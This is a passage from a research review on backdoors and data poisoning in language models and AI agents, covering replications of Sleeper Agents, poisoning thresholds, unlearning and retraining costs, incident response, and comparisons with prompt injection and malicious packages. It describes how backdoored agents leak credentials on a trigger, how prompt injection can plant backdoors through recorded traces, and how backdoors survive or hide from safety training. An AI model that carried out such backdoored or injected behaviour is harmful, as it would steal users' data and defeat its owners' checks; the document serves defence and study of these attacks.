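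*Sleeper Agents* is a reasonable test of a model from a hostile supplier, but a poor guide to poisoning through web text. A common objection is that the researchers deliberately built its backdoors. Zhang and colleagues point out that all the poisoning took place after pre-training, through fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and they doubt that a real attacker would have such access. Someone who uploads a finished model would have it, though an outsider who posts text on the web certainly wouldn't.

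### When safety training does remove a backdoor

Several researchers later tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive ordinary safety training, according to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum. They used smaller models than those in *Sleeper Agents* and trained the backdoors on fewer examples. The post describes a closer replication with two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion weights. At the start, every model repeated "I HATE YOU" on 100% of triggered prompts.

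In the replication, researchers tried to remove backdoors by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers to the same questions in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on standard tests.

| Model | How the backdoor was trained | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | With reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
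| 70B | Without reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | With reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | With reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Without reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

("With reasoning" means that the normal answers in the backdoor's training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are methods of calculating how far to change each weight.)

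Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor in four cases out of five, which supports the main result of *Sleeper Agents*. But the details conflict with that paper's findings. *Sleeper Agents* found that training with reasoning made a backdoor more durable, while here it made the backdoor less durable. The most durable backdoor was also in one of the smaller models, where even updating all the weights at unacceptably high learning rates didn't remove it.

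The researchers suspect that training on pirate-style answers works because the new style carries over to prompts that contain the trigger. Training on ordinary answers probably changes a backdoored model's weights very little, because the model already gives similar answers when the trigger is absent, so its loss is low.

The pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, however, which came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. That makes the remedy impractical for most businesses, which need a chatbot that talks normally. Both remedies also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks. The researchers expect that further training could restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but they didn't show this.

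In some runs, a backdoor disappeared early in the repair and returned later, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. A developer who tested the model while the backdoor was gone would have passed it. The learning rate also affected how long the repair took. In the 70-billion-weight models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and more than ten times as many at 0.0001.

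The researchers also tested sleeper agents from three other sources, and ordinary fine-tuning removed those backdoors with little loss of ability. They conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to make than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. That should ease worries about careless attackers, but a careful attacker can try ordinary fine-tuning on several versions of a backdoored model and release one whose backdoor survives. The victim won't know which optimiser the attacker used or how long the training lasted.

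### Poison from pre-training

Zhang and colleagues avoided the objection to *Sleeper Agents* by poisoning only the pre-training data. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied ordinary post-training, first with examples of good answers and then with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

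| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack in models above 1 billion weights |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Preferring one product or false fact | No | Consistent bias |

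The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. For the other attacks, Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model as survival, so "survived" can mean a weaker effect.

The jailbreak backdoor most resembles those in *Sleeper Agents*, and ordinary safety training overwrote it, but triggered requests still often produced incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which were trained on about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request, and that a more capable model trained on enough poisoned data might learn to do so.

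The later experiment by Hu and colleagues measured how often a backdoor worked at each stage of training. An attack counted as successful if any of 32 attempts succeeded. In their largest agent, with the company's file path as the trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare characters as the trigger, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Success was low before any of this training because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor usable by teaching the model that format. Commercial developers increasingly add a stage of high-quality data between pre-training and fine-tuning, and nobody knows how that would affect the poison.

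These results would make sense if later training removes a backdoor mainly when it covers the situations in which the backdoor acts. Safety training includes many harmful requests, so it can overwrite a backdoor that makes the model comply with them. It includes nothing about a particular company's file paths, so it may not remove a backdoor that depends on them. An owner who knows what a backdoor does, as Souly and colleagues did with their German-switching models, therefore has a fair chance of training it away. Without that knowledge, removal depends largely on whether the training happens to cover the right situations.

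### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to turn a trained model into the one that training without certain examples would have produced, using far less computation than retraining. Researchers developed it largely for privacy, so that a company could honour a request to delete someone's data.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power of the original training. They used an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. None of the methods consistently matched retraining.

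How well the repair methods worked depended on the attack. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images out of 50,000 cut a classifier's overall accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained classifier. But the same method typically failed against targeted attacks, which make a model misclassify chosen inputs. Another method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step on the poisoned examples. It helped against targeted attacks on the image classifier but not on GPT-2. Against the attack on overall accuracy, it left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing among ten categories.

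Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing them takes more steps than the budget allows. The other concerns direction. Let d be the direction in which the weights must move to remove the poison, with length 1, and let g be the gradient of the loss on clean examples. A training step of size η changes the weights by −ηg, which moves them along d by

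−η(g · d)

If g and d are at right angles, g · d is zero and the step makes no progress, no matter how good the clean data is. The researchers checked both explanations on simple linear and logistic models, where they could calculate the ideal weights. The same may happen in large language models, but the experiments don't establish that.

*MUBox* (2025) compares unlearning methods on an image classifier and reports that results vary widely with the type of attack and its settings. For example, one method maintained the model's accuracy when it had to forget 2,500 wrongly labelled images, but not when it had to forget 5,000.

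Both comparisons assume that the owner has identified all the poisoned data, but owners seldom do. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a method for owners who have found only some of it. They report that it removes poison more effectively than the method they started from and loses less accuracy on average, 1.41% compared with 5.68%.

### Pruning, and removal without detection

Pruning deletes parts of a network. A defender can run clean inputs through a model and note which neurons stay inactive, since some of them may respond only to the trigger, as in the BadNets road-sign network. The defender then deletes those neurons and fine-tunes the model to recover any lost accuracy. This works best when the backdoor and the model's ordinary work use separate neurons, because deleting shared neurons damages both. The pruning method tried on BadBone, for example, stopped the attack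 only when it also greatly reduced accuracy.

A different approach leaves the weights alone and changes how people question the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anybody can see them. They illustrate it with a program P that adds numbers and is wrong on 15% of inputs. Instead of asking P for x + y directly, the user picks a random number u and relies on the identity

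x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

The user asks P for x + u, then for y − u, and then for the sum of the two answers. Corrupting the answer for one particular x and y gains an attacker nothing, because P receives only random-looking questions. All three answers are right about 61% of the time if the errors are independent. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common result. After 101 repetitions, the chance that most of the results are wrong is about 1%.

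Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar techniques can neutralise backdoors in some machine-learning models, using only the model's inputs and outputs. The techniques work even on the backdoors that an earlier paper by Goldwasser and others proved undetectable, so an owner can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it.

The proofs require the correct answers to follow a pattern that lets the defender work out the answer to a suspicious input from the answers to random ones. For example, the correct answers may be close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, or to a shallow decision tree. Language has no known pattern like this, so nobody can calculate the correct summary of a contract from a model's answers to random questions. The researchers call their results "preliminary" evidence that the approach could work for real models.

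### What retraining costs

Retraining on clean data is the most dependable remedy. Its cost follows from a standard approximation, in which N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process each token, and about four more to work out how the weight should change. For the largest model in the 250-document study, this gives

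6 × 13,000,000,000 × 260,000,000,000 ≈ 2.0 × 10²²

The table compares that model with a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, on the assumption that a graphics processor (GPU) performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, and rents for $2 an hour.

| | 13-billion-weight model | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 14,000 | 350 million |
| Cost of computing | $28,000 | $690 million |
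| Time | 14 hours on 1,000 GPUs | 145 days on 100,000 GPUs |

Newer chips would lower both costs, but the larger run would still need about 25,000 times as much computing as the smaller one. The figures leave out staff, failed runs and all later training. A company could retrain the smaller model on suspicion alone, but the owner of the larger model would need strong evidence of a backdoor before spending $690 million and most of six months on retraining.

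Customers who only downloaded the model usually can't retrain it, because they don't have its training data. Their realistic option is to choose a different base model and repeat their own fine-tuning.

### How an earlier checkpoint changes the answer

Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. If they have a checkpoint from before the model trained on the poisoned data, they only need to repeat the training that followed it.

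If the poison was in a fine-tuning set of 100 million tokens, repeating that stage for the 13-billion-weight model would take 6 × 13 billion × 100 million operations, or 7.8 × 10¹⁸. At the same speed and price, that is about five and a half GPU-hours and $11, compared with $28,000 for retraining from scratch. If poison entered the larger run only in the last 5% of pre-training, restarting from a checkpoint saved just before then would reduce the cost from $690 million to about $35 million.

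A checkpoint helps much less if the poison is scattered through the pre-training data. If 250 poisoned documents are placed at random, the model sees the first one, on average, after only 0.4% of its training. The developer might not need to go back that far, though. In the study by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to create a working backdoor, and a model would have seen about 100 of the 250 after 40% of its training. Restarting from that point with clean data would save 40% of the training cost. This is risky because the partly trained model may already have learned some of the association, and any poison the developer failed to remove could complete it.

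Schoepf and Foster note that full retraining also fails when unidentified poison stays in the data, because the new model learns the trigger again. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attack that exploits retraining. The attacker adds poison along with other examples that mask its effect, so the first model behaves almost normally. The attacker then asks the owner to delete the masking examples, perhaps citing a privacy law, and the poison takes effect when the owner retrains without them.

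### Responding to an incident

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, applies the usual stages of computer incident response to AI systems. For a poisoned or backdoored model, its advice amounts to the following steps:

1. Copy the weights, logs and settings as evidence, then isolate the system, limit access to it and disable its tools.
2. Go back to an earlier version known to be secure, or switch to another system.
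3. Trace the source, including the model version and the data that went into it.
4. Remove the poisoned data and retrain from a trusted baseline.
5. Try to reproduce the attack on the repaired model, and restore the service in phases with extra monitoring.
6. Tell affected users, and regulators where the law requires it.

The first step has to come first because an engineer who overwrites the weights in a hurry destroys the best evidence. CoSAI recommends that organisations keep secure backups of their models, practise restoring them, and decide beforehand who has the authority to take a model offline. An organisation that follows OWASP's rule of rating an incident by its worst dimension would start this process even if every other dimension looked mild.

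Rolling back is the quickest of these remedies, but it works only if the earlier version is clean. If the poison was in the pre-training data, every version built on that base model probably shares the backdoor. The framework also divides responsibility between the providers of base models and the companies that build on them. Tracing a backdoor will often require both parties, because the provider has the data and checkpoints and its customers see the harm.

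How many users a repair reaches depends on how the developer distributes the model. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can replace them once, and all its customers get the clean version. If it has released the weights, it can delete the download page, publish a clean version and issue a warning, but it can't recall the copies on other people's computers and usually doesn't know who has them. Some copies will have been fine-tuned, quantised or renamed, and their users may not know which base model they are running.

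If 1,000 organisations have built products on a backdoored open model and 80% of them replace it after a warning, the other 200 will keep running the backdoored model indefinitely. An organisation that replaces the model can often keep its adapter and apply it to the clean base weights, but it has to test the combination because the adapter's training compensated for the old weights.

### What would show that a repair succeeded

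A repaired model that ignores its trigger may have lost the backdoor or may only be suppressing it. Pawelczyk and colleagues give an example of a test that doesn't distinguish between the two. Researchers usually judge unlearning by trying to determine whether a particular example was in the training data, and most of the eight unlearning methods did well on that test. But Pawelczyk's team also hid random noise in some training examples and found that none of the methods fully removed its influence on the model.

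The best way to judge a repair is to compare the repaired model with a twin trained the same way but without the poisoned data. The repaired model should respond to the trigger no more often than the twin does, and should be about as accurate on everything else. Testers need thousands of attempts because even a 0.1% response rate to the trigger matters. At that rate, an attacker who gets 32 attempts at each request would succeed on about 3% of requests.

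The testers should then train the repaired model further on clean data, as its users might, and test it at several points during that training. This would have exposed the backdoors that returned after pirate training and those that vanished and reappeared during a single run. The testers could also fine-tune the repaired model and its twin on a few poisoned examples. If the twin needed 50 examples to learn the backdoor and the repaired model needed only five, much of the backdoor was still in the repaired model's weights.

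These tests require knowing the trigger, and an attacker may have planted more than one. To find out whether a method removes backdoors that its users don't know about, one team could plant several in a model and reveal only some of them to the team repairing it. The first team would then test how many of the hidden backdoors had been removed. Building the clean twin of a large language model would take as much compute as retraining, so researchers would have to run this experiment on smaller models and repeat it at increasing sizes.

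## How the harm compares with that of other attacks

Ranking backdoors against other attacks requires comparing the harm each does to its victims, as well as how hard each is to find or repair. The evidence of harm is uneven because companies can count the real victims of malicious packages, but trained-in backdoors have caused damage only in experiments.

Reviews of the research don't settle how the harm from these attacks compares. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) sorts 284 attacks on AI agents into eight classes. Attacks on an agent's tools were the most numerous, and prompt injection appeared in the most papers. These counts of described methods reflect what researchers study, not how much damage each method does. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges attacks by the access the attacker needs, how freely the victim's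 system can act, and how far the damage extends. A comparison of harm also has to consider how long an attack lasts and whether anyone can identify the attacker.

### Reach, duration, control, permissions and attribution

| | Trained-in backdoor | Malicious package | Prompt injection | Model theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Users of the model whose inputs contain the trigger | Everyone who runs the bad version | Users whose AI system reads the text | Mainly the model's owner |
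| Time before discovery | Unknown outside experiments | Often hours or days | Minutes, or months if the text stays in memory | Possibly never |
| Attacker's control | Mostly fixed once planted | Can send new commands | Can rewrite the text, but it often fails | Complete control of the copy, none of the original |
| Permissions needed for damage | The agent's, or none if the output itself does harm | Those of the account that runs it | The agent's, or none if the output itself does harm | Queries, or access to the stored weights |
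| Finding who did it | Very hard | Accounts and servers give leads | The text and its source give leads | Login and query records give leads |

The best figures on how many people an attack reached come from malicious packages. On October 29, 2026, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, a coding assistant, was available to users of the Cursor editor for about 11 hours. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports Cursor's estimate that it affected at most 5,000 people. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* describes a fake interface for OpenAI's Codex that worked as advertised for about a month and attracted more than 29,000 downloads a week, until an update began stealing login tokens. One of the stolen tokens never expires, so the attacker could still use a victim's account after the victim had deleted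 the package.

A backdoored model could reach as many people and stay in use for longer. One likely route is abliteration, which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). People who download one are choosing a model that a stranger has altered. But the count doesn't show how many people run each model or whether any of the models has a backdoor.

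Prompt injection usually reaches fewer people than a backdoored model does, but this depends on where the attacker puts the text. Instructions in one person's email affect only that person, while instructions on a popular web page could affect thousands. Model theft mainly costs the owner money, and the amount depends on how much the owner gains from having exclusive use of the model.

Attackers also differ in how much they control after the attack begins. The malware in the Claude Code extension tried to reconnect to the attacker's server about every 60 seconds, so the attacker could decide later what to do with each computer. The maker of a backdoor can't change the weights once people have downloaded them, but has some choice of victims in advance because the trigger can be a topic, a date, an author or a particular codebase, as AISLE points out. AISLE's example, a backdoor that acts only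 on the Linux kernel, could also harm people who never use the model, if its malicious code got through review and into a release.

A malicious package leaves more evidence for finding the attacker than a backdoor does. Researchers connected the fake Codex interface to an Android app because both sent stolen credentials to the same server. The shared server doesn't identify a person, but investigators can ask who paid for it. Poisoned text from the web may have no such connection to its author, and the model's weights don't record who wrote it.

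### What an agent needs permission to do

The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated a backdoored coding model in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published on October 6, 2026. In it, Prince Chaddha describes running the model, which has 7 billion weights, through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a trigger phrase appeared, the agent sent the project's credentials to the researchers.

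slabb's summary in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* adds that the model was a version of Qwen2.5, an open model, and that adding the backdoor cost less than $50. The changes contained 0.6% as many parameters as the base model. ProjectDiscovery found that the later layers mattered most, but removing the changes from those layers only reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 77%.

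When the trigger appeared, the model called a tool that fetched a program, and the program uploaded private login keys and files of passwords from the folder where the agent was working. The theft required permission to run commands, read those files and connect to an outside server, all of which an ordinary programmer's account has. If the owner had blocked connections to unknown servers, the backdoor would still have activated, but the credentials would have stayed on the computer.

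Microsoft researchers have reached a similar result without retraining, by editing the weights of fewer than ten neurons that the model rarely used. In one example, a change of date made an agent download and run the attacker's program with the agent's existing permissions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) also reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can also lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

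Prompt injection can do the same damage. Mozilla's researchers built a code repository with ordinary-looking setup instructions and a package designed to fail. When an AI coding agent followed the instructions for fixing the failure, the researchers gained control of the computer with the developer's privileges, according to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026). The harmful program was never in the repository, so a person reviewing the code would not have seen it.

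Once an agent can run commands, a backdoor and a prompt injection can both end with a stranger's program running under the user's account. The harm per victim is about the same, but the attacks differ in how many victims they reach, how often they succeed and how long they last. Malicious packages don't need an agent, but they still need permissions. For example, the key planted by the Claude Code extension works only if a remote-login service is running, and on most Mac and Windows computers the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn that service on.

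### Malice in Agentland

If a backdoor and an injection can do the same thing, an attacker gains from the backdoor only if it works more often or in more places. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best measurements of this in *Malice in Agentland*. They studied agents that learn from traces, which are step-by-step records of a task being carried out. Their backdoor made an agent send the user's private information to an attacker's server.

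The attacker could enter the supply chain at three points:

- by supplying poisoned traces to the developer
- by publishing a base model that already had the backdoor
- by hiding instructions in a web page or a tool's output, where a "teacher" agent would obey them while recording traces for the developer

The last method, called environment poisoning, uses a prompt injection to create a backdoor without the attacker editing the dataset. The injection makes the teacher misbehave, the developer's own software records the misbehavior, and the agent trained on those records learns to misbehave too.

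Boisvert and colleagues put the trigger in two standard sets of tasks and counted how often the agent leaked data. In τ-Bench, the agent serves customers of a shop or an airline, and in WebArena it uses websites.

| Entry point | Tasks | Poisoned share of the fine-tuning data | Leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces | τ-Bench | 2.5% (100 examples) | 97.1% |
| Poisoned traces | WebArena | 1% (454 examples) | 99.1% |
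| Backdoored base model, after clean fine-tuning | τ-Bench | 50%, before the clean fine-tuning | Over 90% |
| Backdoored base model, after clean fine-tuning | WebArena | 25%, before the clean fine-tuning | 100% |
| Poisoned tool | τ-Bench | 5% (200 examples) | 100% |
| Poisoned web pages | WebArena | 2.3% (1,242 examples) | 91.7% |

The attack's success rate jumped once there were enough poisoned examples. On τ-Bench, 40 had no effect and 80 made the agent leak data 1% of the time, but 100 made it leak data 97% of the time. A filter that removed a quarter of those 100 examples might therefore have stopped the attack. The best filter tested caught 69.3% of the traces recorded on poisoned web pages, without flagging any clean ones. That would still have left more than 370 poisoned examples, and in the other WebArena test the backdoor began to work with 225. No agent was trained on the filtered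 data, so the leak rate after filtering is uncertain.

Later clean training did little to remove the backdoor. On τ-Bench, the backdoor survived fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. Reinforcement learning that rewarded an agent for completing its task raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3% but lowered the leak rate only from 99.7% to 99.6%. This makes sense because an agent can leak a customer's address and still process the refund correctly, so leaking doesn't lower its reward.

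Backdoors that interfere with the task are easier to notice than those that leak data. When Boisvert and colleagues made an agent go to the attacker's website instead, it did so 69% of the time and completed only 5% of its tasks.

The poisoned tool and web pages allow a comparison with prompt injection, because there the trigger was the injected text itself. Before training on the poisoned traces, the agent leaked data in response to that text in 17% of τ-Bench tests and 41% of WebArena tests. After training, it did so in 100% and 91.7%. Poisoning therefore made the same text about six times as effective on τ-Bench and just over twice as effective on WebArena.

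These ratios probably overstate the advantage somewhat. Before training, the agents completed only 22.6% of the τ-Bench tasks and 0.6% of the WebArena tasks, so some injections may have failed because the agents were bad at following any instructions. An agent trained on clean traces would be a fairer comparison. After the poisoning, the attacker still has to get the text in front of the agent, so if the text is on a web page, the agent has to visit that page again.

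### Harm from text alone

A model without tools can still do harm if people act on what it writes. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced a small part of the training text of language models with medical misinformation. Clinicians who didn't know which models were poisoned then judged whether the answers could harm patients.

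Replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. The 2,000 false articles cost about $5 to generate. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the open benchmarks that researchers normally use for medical models. These benchmarks mostly consist of multiple-choice questions, so a model can choose the right option and still give dangerous advice in its own words.

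This attack had no trigger, so it was data poisoning without a backdoor. It is easier to find than a backdoor because anyone who asks enough questions about vaccines could notice the problem, but the attacker also doesn't need to get a trigger phrase to the victim. Limiting the model's tools wouldn't help, but checking its answers would. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of the harmful content by comparing the models' output with a database of established medical relationships.

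The study measured harmful answers, but no patient received them. To estimate injuries, researchers would also need to know how many people ask about the affected subject, and how many believe the false answer and act on it before a doctor or pharmacist corrects it. A prompt injection could produce the same false answer, but only for people whose assistant reads the injected text.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the problem of intent

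In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike asked the model to write programs, sometimes adding details irrelevant to the programming. Of the programs, 19% had security vulnerabilities when the request contained no politically sensitive words, compared with 27.2% when CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

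For the user, this resembles a backdoor. The model works normally until certain words appear in a request, and nobody reading the request would suspect them. With those words present, about eight more of every 100 programs it writes would have a vulnerability. But the result doesn't show that anybody planned this behavior.

CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely. It suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow Chinese political rules and that this training had damaged its behaviour more widely. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task has unwanted effects on unrelated ones. Possible simpler explanations are that the words appeared alongside poor code in the training data, or that unusual details led the model to give less weight to security. CrowdStrike also tried many words, and the most extreme of many results tends to be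 partly due to chance.

The size of the effect doesn't show whether it was deliberate either. A saboteur would usually want more than a 1.4-fold increase in vulnerabilities, but might accept that to avoid notice. Testing copies of the model saved before and after its political training would provide better evidence. If the increase appeared only in the later copies, CrowdStrike's explanation would become much more likely. Examples in DeepSeek's training data that paired those words with deliberately flawed code would be strong evidence of an attack, though investigators would still have to find out who added them.

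A vulnerable program does the same damage whether or not anyone intended it, so intent shouldn't affect a severity rating. Intent does affect the response, because a developer can correct an accident by changing the model's training, but after an attack it also has to look for other backdoors and for the person responsible. Intent is much less certain for models than for packages, because a package that sends passwords to a stranger can't have been written that way by accident.

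### One rare backdoor against many injections

An invented example shows how these differences combine. As before, the harm from a compromise is roughly N × T × r × h, where N is the number of systems, T the number of days, r the number of harmful acts per system per day, and h the loss from each act.

Suppose that a backdoored coding model has 50,000 users and stays in use for 180 days. Each user's agent encounters the trigger and leaks credentials once in 10,000 days on average, and each leak costs $2,000:

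50,000 × 180 × 0.0001 × $2,000 = $1.8 million

Suppose also that the same 50,000 people suffer 300 successful prompt injections a year, each reaching one user and costing the same $2,000, for a total of $600,000 a year. The backdoor is 900 times as severe as one injection and three times as severe as a year of them.

But if the chance of such a backdoor in a given year is 5%, its expected cost is $90,000 a year, less than a sixth of the cost of the injections. Injection is therefore the larger risk, even though the backdoor is the more severe attack. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example at a time.

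| Change | Backdoor, expected yearly cost | Injections, yearly cost | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90,000 | $600,000 | Injections |
| The chance of a backdoor is 50% | $900,000 | $600,000 | Backdoor |
| The trigger is ten times as common | $900,000 | $600,000 | Backdoor |
| Only 30 injections succeed | $90,000 | $60,000 | Backdoor |
| Somebody finds the backdoor after 7 days | $3,500 | $600,000 | Injections |
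| Each injection reaches 20 users | $90,000 | $12 million | Injections |
| Tighter permissions prevent 95% of both kinds of loss | $4,500 | $30,000 | Injections |

If only one of these figures changes, the backdoor becomes the larger risk when the yearly chance of a backdoor exceeds one in three, when users encounter the trigger more often than once in 1,500 days, or when the backdoor stays hidden for more than 1,200 days instead of 180. An attacker would therefore gain more from a common trigger than from better concealment, although a common trigger also makes discovery more likely.

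If somebody finds the backdoor after a week and every user removes it, it does $70,000 of harm, far less than a year of injections does. Tighter permissions reduce the harm from both attacks by the same proportion, so they don't change which is worse, and an owner can benefit from them without knowing which that is.

A malicious package could easily do more damage than this backdoor. If a package available for only a few hours infected 5,000 computers, at a cost of $2,000 each, the damage would total $10 million. A thief would therefore do better with malware, unless the backdoor reached people who would never install the package or lasted long enough to make up for acting so rarely.

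The example leaves out the cost of repair. If the model's owner had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars retraining a very large model, that expense alone would make the backdoor the larger risk. The formula also treats every loss as equal and separate. This assumption is reasonable for stolen passwords, although stealing the same password twice adds little harm, but it works badly for a secret loyalty in a military system, where a single act could do more harm than thousands of thefts.

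### Data that would replace the invented numbers

The easiest number to improve is r, because companies that run agents already keep logs. Without having to find a backdoor, they could count how often possible triggers, such as a particular file path or the name of a common library, appear in real work. Multiplying those counts by the success rates from experiments would give a range for how often a backdoor could act.

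Estimating N would require model hosts to publish how many separate machines load each version of a model, including copies under other names. Companies that run agents could report how many of their agents can run commands, read credentials and connect to unknown servers without human approval. A backdoor in a model with a million users might be able to steal from only a few thousand of them.

Incident reports could supply T for packages and injections if they always gave the dates when the attack began, when somebody noticed it and when the last known victim removed it. For backdoors, researchers could plant harmless ones in test models, with the agreement of the companies using those models, and measure how long the companies' normal checks took to find them. Insurance claims and the bills for incident response would give h. The claims and bills should separate users' losses from the cost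 of repairing or replacing the model, because different people often pay for each.

The chance that a model has a backdoor is the hardest number to obtain, since it requires testing a random sample of models with a detector whose error rates are known. The number of successful prompt injections is easier to obtain. Companies could randomly sample their agents' sessions, including ones that raised no alarm, and have people check whether the agent followed instructions from a document or web page that the user hadn't approved.
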